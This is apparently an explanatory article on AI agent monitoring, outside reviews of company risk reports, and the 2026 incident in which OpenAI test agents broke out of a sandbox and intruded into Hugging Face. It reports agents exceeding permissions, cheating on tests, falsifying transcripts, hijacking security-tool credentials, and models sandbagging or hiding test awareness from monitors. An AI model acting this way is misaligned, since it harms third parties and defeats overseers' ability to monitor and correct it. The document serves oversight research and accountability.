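The most important result is that one strategy almost always evaded the monitor. If an agent discovered it, the high catch rates against other strategies would offer no protection. Anthropic thinks an agent is unlikely to discover it. When models devised the attacks, with varying amounts of information about that strategy, the monitor caught them in 14 of 15 cases, and Mythos Preview did not name the system's known weaknesses when asked to guess them. But the company concedes that its defences depend significantly on obscurity and would work less well against a model that had learned the details.

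*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) also warns that a monitor's measured miss rate can vary with the attacks its testers select. Anthropic separately tested its training-time monitors on known reward hacks, which are ways of earning a reward without properly doing the task. The monitors reliably detected about 90% of these hacks, and Charnock and colleagues report that the monitors withstood single attempts at disguise but not repeated ones.

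A monitor might also cover up misconduct by another copy of the same model. Anthropic ran a few small tests of situations in which a misaligned monitor might do this and saw nothing concerning, but it says the scenarios were probably not very realistic. When a reader raised the same concern about OpenAI, the company researcher who had posted *How we monitor internal coding agents* replied that several monitors, including older models, check every run.

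### Why outsiders cannot calculate overall effectiveness

That post announced that OpenAI monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The underlying paper puts the unmonitored share at under 0.1%, mostly from custom or local setups. Both figures cover only coding agents at work inside the company, not everything its models do there. For example, the monitors were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

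OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, along with others they had missed. A reader of the post objected that matching employee reports was an easy standard to meet. The researcher replied that the models' reasoning currently made attacks easy to spot, and that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was a high priority. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, common problems such as evading restrictions each affected less than 1% of traffic, while scheming and sabotage had appeared only in synthetic tests. Nobody has seen sabotage in real use, which is reassuring to the extent that the monitor would have caught it.

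GovAI studied what OpenAI and Anthropic had published and concluded that outsiders cannot assess how effective their offline monitoring is overall. It knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject. GovAI objected that OpenAI's evidence, which shows its monitoring matching employees' reports, proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Anthropic publishes catch rates for synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person.

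Anthropic has reported only a small test of the filter for one of its monitors, in its April update. It planted five transcripts in a day's traffic, and the filter forwarded four. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. If coverage were 95% and the catch rate 87%, the share of harmful acts reaching a reviewer could be anywhere from 23% to 82%. Anthropic had not run a similar test on the filter for its other monitor, and it regularly changed its filters without checking whether they had begun to discard more real cases.

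Better figures would not be hard to produce. GovAI recommends that companies report how many synthetic attacks reach human reviewers and how many of those the reviewers escalate.

### Model reasoning as evidence

Much of a monitor's success depends on whether it can read the agent's reasoning. METR measured the benefit by giving agents a main task and a secret second task at the same time, such as copying a phrase into a file or installing software with a known security flaw. METR told the monitor only about the main task. The monitor read the transcript and estimated how likely it was that the agent was doing something else. METR set the threshold so that each monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs.

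With GPT-5 as the agent, monitors that could not see its reasoning caught 52% of completed side tasks on average, while those that could see it caught 80%. METR originally reported a gain of more than 50 percentage points, but corrected the figures in July 2026. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, seeing the reasoning raised the rate only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had summaries of that reasoning instead of the full text.

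These results support having monitors read agents' reasoning, but they don't predict how a company's own monitor will perform. The average includes weak, old monitors, and METR found that stronger ones did better. But a 5% false-positive rate would produce 50,000 false alarms in the million-session example. METR also notes that few of the agents seriously tried to hide what they were doing.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, finds that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor. The paper's main measure multiplies the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches by the share of harmless runs that it correctly leaves alone, so random guessing scores 0.25. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but a bad way to choose a monitor when harm is rare. A monitor that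 catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones scores 0.81. One that catches 80% and wrongly flags 1% scores 0.79, although it gives reviewers a tenth as many false alarms.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that reasoning models almost universally failed the first tests of whether they could control what they wrote in their reasoning, which OpenAI ran alongside the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking. This is encouraging for monitoring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning will find it hard to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

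Later results are less comforting. Charnock and colleagues cite tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 at controlling its reasoning, and substantially better at completing tasks without writing any reasoning down. OpenAI also found that Astra, when prompted, could deliberately do badly on tests without alerting monitors designed to detect this. Models can also leave things out of their reasoning without being prompted to. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic, using tools that examine a model's internal activity, found that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down, so a monitor that read only the written reasoning would have missed it.

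Training can make the problem worse. If a model's rewards depend on what its reasoning looks like, it may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Charnock and colleagues report that a technical error at Anthropic made rewards depend on reasoning in 8% of training episodes. OpenAI has admitted to similar accidents with several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce it. When Anthropic added a new classifier to its higher-risk training environments in August, it modified the classifier to avoid teaching the model to evade it.

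Kale and colleagues found that agents were also substantially harder to catch when they knew about the monitoring, and that giving the monitor more information helped less than the researchers had expected. Tests on agents that don't know about the monitoring may therefore overstate how well the monitor works. Companies need to repeat these tests with each new model and check how much their monitors can still catch from agents' actions alone.

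### Unforeseen behaviour and human decisions

Tests cover only the failures that testers have thought of. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from Anthropic's computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but later stages of the pipeline dropped them, probably because the filter focused on a list of more serious risks. Anthropic said it would have wanted to see them.

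Real use can fill some of these gaps. The same pipeline found several of the most dangerous things Mythos Preview did inside the company, as well as some dishonesty that nobody had noticed. Anthropic has added real cases to its tests, which should make them more realistic, but it can add only cases that a monitor or an employee caught.

Tests of software also show little about how people respond to a flag. Anthropic's staff are less likely to investigate a rare failure that has no clear path to serious harm, and the company has not evaluated how well its investigations work. It expects investigations to catch blatant misalignment, but perhaps not subtler cases where the evidence is ambiguous. A company could add synthetic attacks to the review queue without telling staff and time how long they take to escalate each one. It would be much harder to test whether a manager would halt an expensive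 training run in response to a flag, because someone would have to reveal the exercise before the run stopped.

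## Outside reviews of companies' safety claims

Companies publish too little for outsiders to judge their monitoring, but a few evaluators have seen more. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), the group has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. It has also assessed four companies together. These reviews cover monitoring, but they mainly examine whether a company's evidence supports its claim that the risk from its models is low.

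### How a review works

The company writes a risk report and gives the evaluator a fuller version under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator asks questions, compares the claims with its own tests of the model and drafts a review. The company reads the draft and often revises its report, and then the evaluator revises the review. In two cases METR published both versions of its review and asked readers to rely on the one based on the company's original report.

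METR breaks each company report into its main claims. For each claim, it asks whether the company has presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees. It calls an objection critical only if the problem makes METR disagree significantly with the report's key conclusion. METR raised no critical objections in its first three reviews, although it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in the third. Both judgments were possible because METR sometimes agrees with a company for reasons the company never gave.

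### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the first exercise as practice for obligations the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written safety commitments. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its reasons were that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

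METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about two months of work. METR saw the unredacted report, an internal critique, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. It also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the company had to confirm or explain, including that it had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. METR had first used such a checklist with OpenAI, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident in its evaluation of GPT-5.

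Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Other evidence was harder to check. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next. It considered running Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of misbehaving agents, but dropped the idea after talking to the company's researchers, because the agents' behaviours did not closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. METR therefore had to judge the monitors' accuracy from evidence Anthropic supplied.

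METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might have learned misaligned habits, and might recognise tests, without either showing in its written reasoning. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic fixed many of these, so the final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new.

METR also recommended testing the monitors on models built to misbehave or on incidents that people had found. Anthropic's April 2026 update included both kinds of test, though the company may have planned them anyway.

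### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic made the same claim about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, but its argument relied less on the model being unreliable and more on tests of its behaviour. Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its assessment had found none, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. It added that the model had limited ability to reason in ways people could not follow or to carry out complex long-term plans.

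For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published on 12 March, METR saw five passages that the public could not see, another internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed with the report's overall conclusion, but was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals, partly because the model might recognise the tests.

METR had also seen misbehaviour in its own tests. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and cheating-detection methods for the two models. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Although this cheating does not amount to a hidden plan, METR thought it made other undetected misbehaviour more plausible.

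METR's other large objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do, since it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR also said it would have been less confident in its verdict if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A model used only internally has no such record, so its reviewer would need better evidence from the company than METR had.

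After Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of the two significant issues was that Anthropic had considered only misalignment caused by reinforcement learning (training by reward), although it could also arise at other stages. METR's doubts about the behavioural tests remained. Resolving them takes new experiments to find out how often a model recognises tests and how its behaviour changes when it does, whereas a company can repair a gap in its argument within three weeks.

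In its review, METR also recommended raising the share of activity monitored in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. The wider coverage that Anthropic described in April partly met this recommendation. METR also recommended using several different models for important automated reviews.

### The automated-R&D section

A separate review of the survey of 16 employees soon followed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered automated R&D, the danger that a model could do research by itself and so speed up the development of dangerous technology, including stronger AI. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model doing this was very low. The survey was the main evidence for this conclusion, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests and they could no longer show that it lacked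 the necessary abilities.

The key question for the 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the most sceptical answer they could choose was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%. Anthropic could therefore have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold even if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low.

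The survey's wording may also have steered people. Its introduction described it as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees nevertheless gave answers that implied a higher risk. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees whose answers suggested low risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

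METR saw the questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal critique and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. It had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard to change their answer. But on 8 May it concluded that the report did not adequately support the report's own conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had had to rely only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research.

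METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the unanswered question, and prepared a second version of the review that assumed this correction. The second version has one fewer significant issue and one fewer minor issue, but the verdict is the same.

Another of METR's objections became more important later. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that a model could speed up AI development enormously without fully automating it, for example by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

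### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next risk report ran to 186 pages and covered February to July 2026. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but changed the rating because it had become less certain. METR published its review of the section on this risk on 20 October. METR's list of updates does not include the verdict, and the fact that it published a review does not mean it endorsed the section.

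The report left automated R&D at "low". By then Anthropic had set a clearer threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold and invited METR to examine the claim.

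METR conducted its review from 12 August to 29 October, using far better evidence than a survey. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's description of the evidence, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld a few other items.

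The findings came out on 5 November. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

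METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them 12 times as productive. It also warned that the index might exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

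These figures do not settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. A doubling is well within the confidence interval, but so are lower values. Anthropic also made its claim in August, while METR's estimate is for October, so both could be right. Ajeya Cotra of METR said, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that it looked to her as if the company had already crossed the threshold.

Readers have little chance of judging for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including how it measured up to its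 policy, along with new safety and security measures.

### Four companies at once

A review of one company's report is limited to the argument the company chose to make. In February 2026, METR began an assessment in which it chose the question itself. It asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

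METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote each company a private report, agreed with the company on which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report. Because METR assessed companies rather than individual models, it did not have to wait for a product release.

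METR organised its evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity.

METR tested agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions.

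METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Its evidence came from public reports, incidents that companies had disclosed privately, and cheating in its own tests. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

**Opportunity.** The most advanced models still needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitors that read this reasoning were likely to work. Real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool them. METR's separate exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI found gaps in the companies' internal monitoring.

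METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

That conclusion is useful and more worrying than what the companies' own reports had concluded about sabotage, although it answers a different question, since a small rogue deployment need not lead to a catastrophe. It also relies heavily on the investigation. If agents can start a deployment that would not survive a search, somebody at the company still has to notice a reason to search.

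The companies could not veto the public report, which gave METR more freedom than in its earlier reviews. They could still limit its contents in other ways. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without METR announcing it, so readers cannot know whether another company joined and then withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it thought those facts were highly relevant to its conclusions.

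METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell from its report which of the four companies had the worst monitoring.

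### Government testing of ChatGPT Agent

Government institutes have tested products more directly. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and act on a user's behalf. OpenAI described two institutes' work on the product in a post that September. One of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

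CAISI's engineers first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent through text it read, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

The UK's AI Security Institute examined the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI used them to change its software, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers.

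This work continued into 2026, when the UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra's control over its reasoning. Such testing has a practical advantage over reviewing a risk report, because an attack that works half the time is clearly a significant issue and the company can test its fix. But finding and fixing flaws does not reveal how many remain, and the public still learned the details mostly from OpenAI.

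### What a negative verdict achieved

METR's May review was the clearest case of an evaluator publicly faulting a company's argument, but it had little immediate effect. METR expected a correction about one survey answer. It did not ask Anthropic to restrict Opus 4.6 and had little reason to, since it agreed that the risk was very low. The review also came after customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and it did not apply to the stronger Mythos Preview.

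The later effects may have been larger. In May METR advised Anthropic to track measures beyond surveys, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research, and in the autumn METR received data of both kinds. By then, METR's objection that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it had become the central question. The May review may not have been the reason for the new data, since McCandlish said Anthropic began this work earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. But the review did put the weakness of the old evidence on record before Anthropic made its next claim.

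Anthropic could have blocked the May review because it still had a general right to veto publication, but it did not use the veto and redacted nothing. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if none had appeared. This seems a better arrangement than the silent exit in the four-company assessment, even though the companies there had no veto over the final report.

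### Could a company mislead its reviewers?

The reviews work well when the company is honest but mistaken. The question about training pressure in 2025 prompted Anthropic to look again and correct itself. In the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic volunteered that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, the side-task benchmark, had methodological problems. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in the others.

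A company that wanted to deceive METR could have given a false answer in either case. In 2025 METR tried to guard against this by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR interviewed one person, who reported nothing substantially inconsistent with the answers.

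One interview is a weak check. If a tenth of the relevant staff know that an answer is false and would say so, the chance of exposing it is 10% with one randomly chosen interviewee, 41% with five, and 79% with 15. Volunteers are not a random sample, and someone who knows about a deception may be afraid to mention it. METR also asked whether any whistleblower had complained about the risk report, but it put the question to the company itself, Anthropic, which said it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks.

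Anthropic also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 check a draft of the August 2026 report. The company gave the model access to internal documents, chat channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest. Such a quick check is worth having to catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest company could choose which documents to give the model and discard an unfavorable review.

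It is harder for a company to mislead METR when METR runs its own tests, provided the company supplies the model it really uses. Public use also helps, because thousands of customers would eventually notice if a model were far more capable than its developer claimed. Neither testing nor public use protects much against false statements about what happens inside the company, such as how many flags its staff ignored last month. To check those statements, an evaluator has to choose for itself which records to open and which people to question.

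## What the incidents of 2026 revealed about monitoring

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July, although some of its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. Anthropic, Google and Meta also had incidents in 2026, but the Hugging Face case has an unusually full public record because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts and outside investigators read the agents' transcripts.

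### A test without monitors

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers. It relied on a sandbox, a closed computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, played a smaller part.

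Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. They began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. They also exploited flaws in the server to get onto the internet, where they found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the programs that process datasets for its website) and downloaded four private code repositories.

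OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents did not run on these evaluations, so its catch rate made no difference. The evidence would have been easy to read. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) quotes an agent that wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 12 May, agents in a training run posted the first known message on the package server, which served as an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found agents reaching the internet without permission.

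On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By then, agents had held administrator rights over the server for several hours.

The agents' traffic knocked the server out late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage the next day found the break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They started a rebuilt server, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC that night, agents were on the internet again.

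Detection had worked twice by this point, and the failures came afterwards. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it, or did not see its significance, when they dealt with the July break-in. The company also seems to have treated the problem as a faulty server. Repairing the server was sensible, but agents that had spent weeks looking for ways around their restrictions would probably look for another way.

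Even a monitor that works well can leave an agent enough time to attack the monitoring system. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the test came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and was not directly related to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox.

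### What the victim could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools and reported it to law enforcement, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's role was still not public when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the case on 20 July.

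OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Neither company had been able to identify the attacker from its own records, but they could do so quickly once they compared them.

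Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it recovered them from logs on an outside machine the agents had used as a base, and matched them to its own platform's logs. Hugging Face had trouble finding a model to help. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, commercial models' safety controls wrongly flagged the attack data as harmful, so the company ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem at OpenAI until the company let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity classifiers. Anyone investigating such an attack needs to arrange access to a suitable model in advance, because refusals could delay the work by a day while agents are still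 active.

These logs recorded what the agents did but not why. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Fortune suggested that the models might not have seen what they did as cheating. The transcripts later showed that many agents had recognised the attack as outside their task, and some had written that it was unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in anyway.

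The transcripts also suggest a different main motive from the one in Fortune and OpenAI's own report, which both described agents looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the motives and the investigators had little time to check its work.

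### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They took no payment. The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed.

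The review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended, or how well the company investigated and repaired it. OpenAI is therefore the only source for much of what is known about why its monitoring failed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates under review as 7 to 13 July. The formal review period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The warnings in May and the slow response on 19 July fell outside the review period.

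#### Getting the right transcripts

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, but the investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. At their request, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full contents of the board. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method was reasonable, but it missed most of the activity.

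On their second visit, the investigators discovered that the transcripts were incomplete. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could identify the agents behind only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

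For the third visit, OpenAI searched the test runs for every transcript that mentioned the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their check with another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely source of six more. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most of the rest had disappeared when the agents' computing environments restarted or when transcripts ended early.

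The fuller data also revealed that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which a two-day review would have missed. The check is worth copying because it tested the company's selection of transcripts against a record the company had not selected. Without the message board, the investigators would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's word that the set was nearly complete.

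#### Counting the messages

Some accounts of the incident mention 1.2 million messages and others about 70,000. Both numbers describe the same board, but the larger one counts each piece of a file separately. Agents could post only short entries, so they split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, which made up most of the roughly 1.2 million entries. With the files reassembled, the board held about 6,000 files, 63,000 ordinary messages and a smaller number of items that the investigators did not fully classify. These add up to a little over 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, roughly 700 of which took part in the attack.

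#### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A two-million-token transcript contains about 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credit from OpenAI, and checked selected passages themselves.

The analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

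GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but thought they might not have noticed if it had. Using another company's model for part of the analysis would have reduced this risk, if OpenAI had been willing to let that model read the transcripts. The basic facts are more reliable than the interpretations, because the investigators could check the transcripts against the message board and Hugging Face's timeline.

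The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text. They also admit that they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected some decisions about drafting and redactions.

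A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. That would have let them examine the failed monitoring, which this investigation could not do.

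### Records that agents had altered

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done. A transcript might show one command while the agent's computer ran another, or show a result that the command had not produced. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones, because a successful forgery would be hard to see.

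OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have meant attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which the investigators never saw succeed. It should explain the discrepancy, because a monitor that trusts a false entry could approve an action that differed from the record. Here too, the company needs a second record that the agent cannot reach.

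The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained the flag. They rarely wrote about hiding from people, and the investigators found no evidence that they disguised their reasoning. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on what their reasoning looks like, so training gave the agents no reason to hide it. If so, reading the reasoning would have worked well in July but might not work with a model trained differently.

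Other agents did not help with monitoring. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them alerted one.

### How long detection and disclosure took

The other incidents show different delays. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, in cases going back to April. An incident involving Australia's Medicare portal took place on 18 June, and the government heard about it on 10 September. Google confirmed its incident only after a press report.

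| Incident | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early warnings | Internal team sees unauthorised activity, about 26 May | Alert that leads to a shutdown, 19 July | About 54 days |
| Hugging Face | Agents first extract data from its servers, 11 July | Hugging Face shuts them out, 13 July | 2 days |
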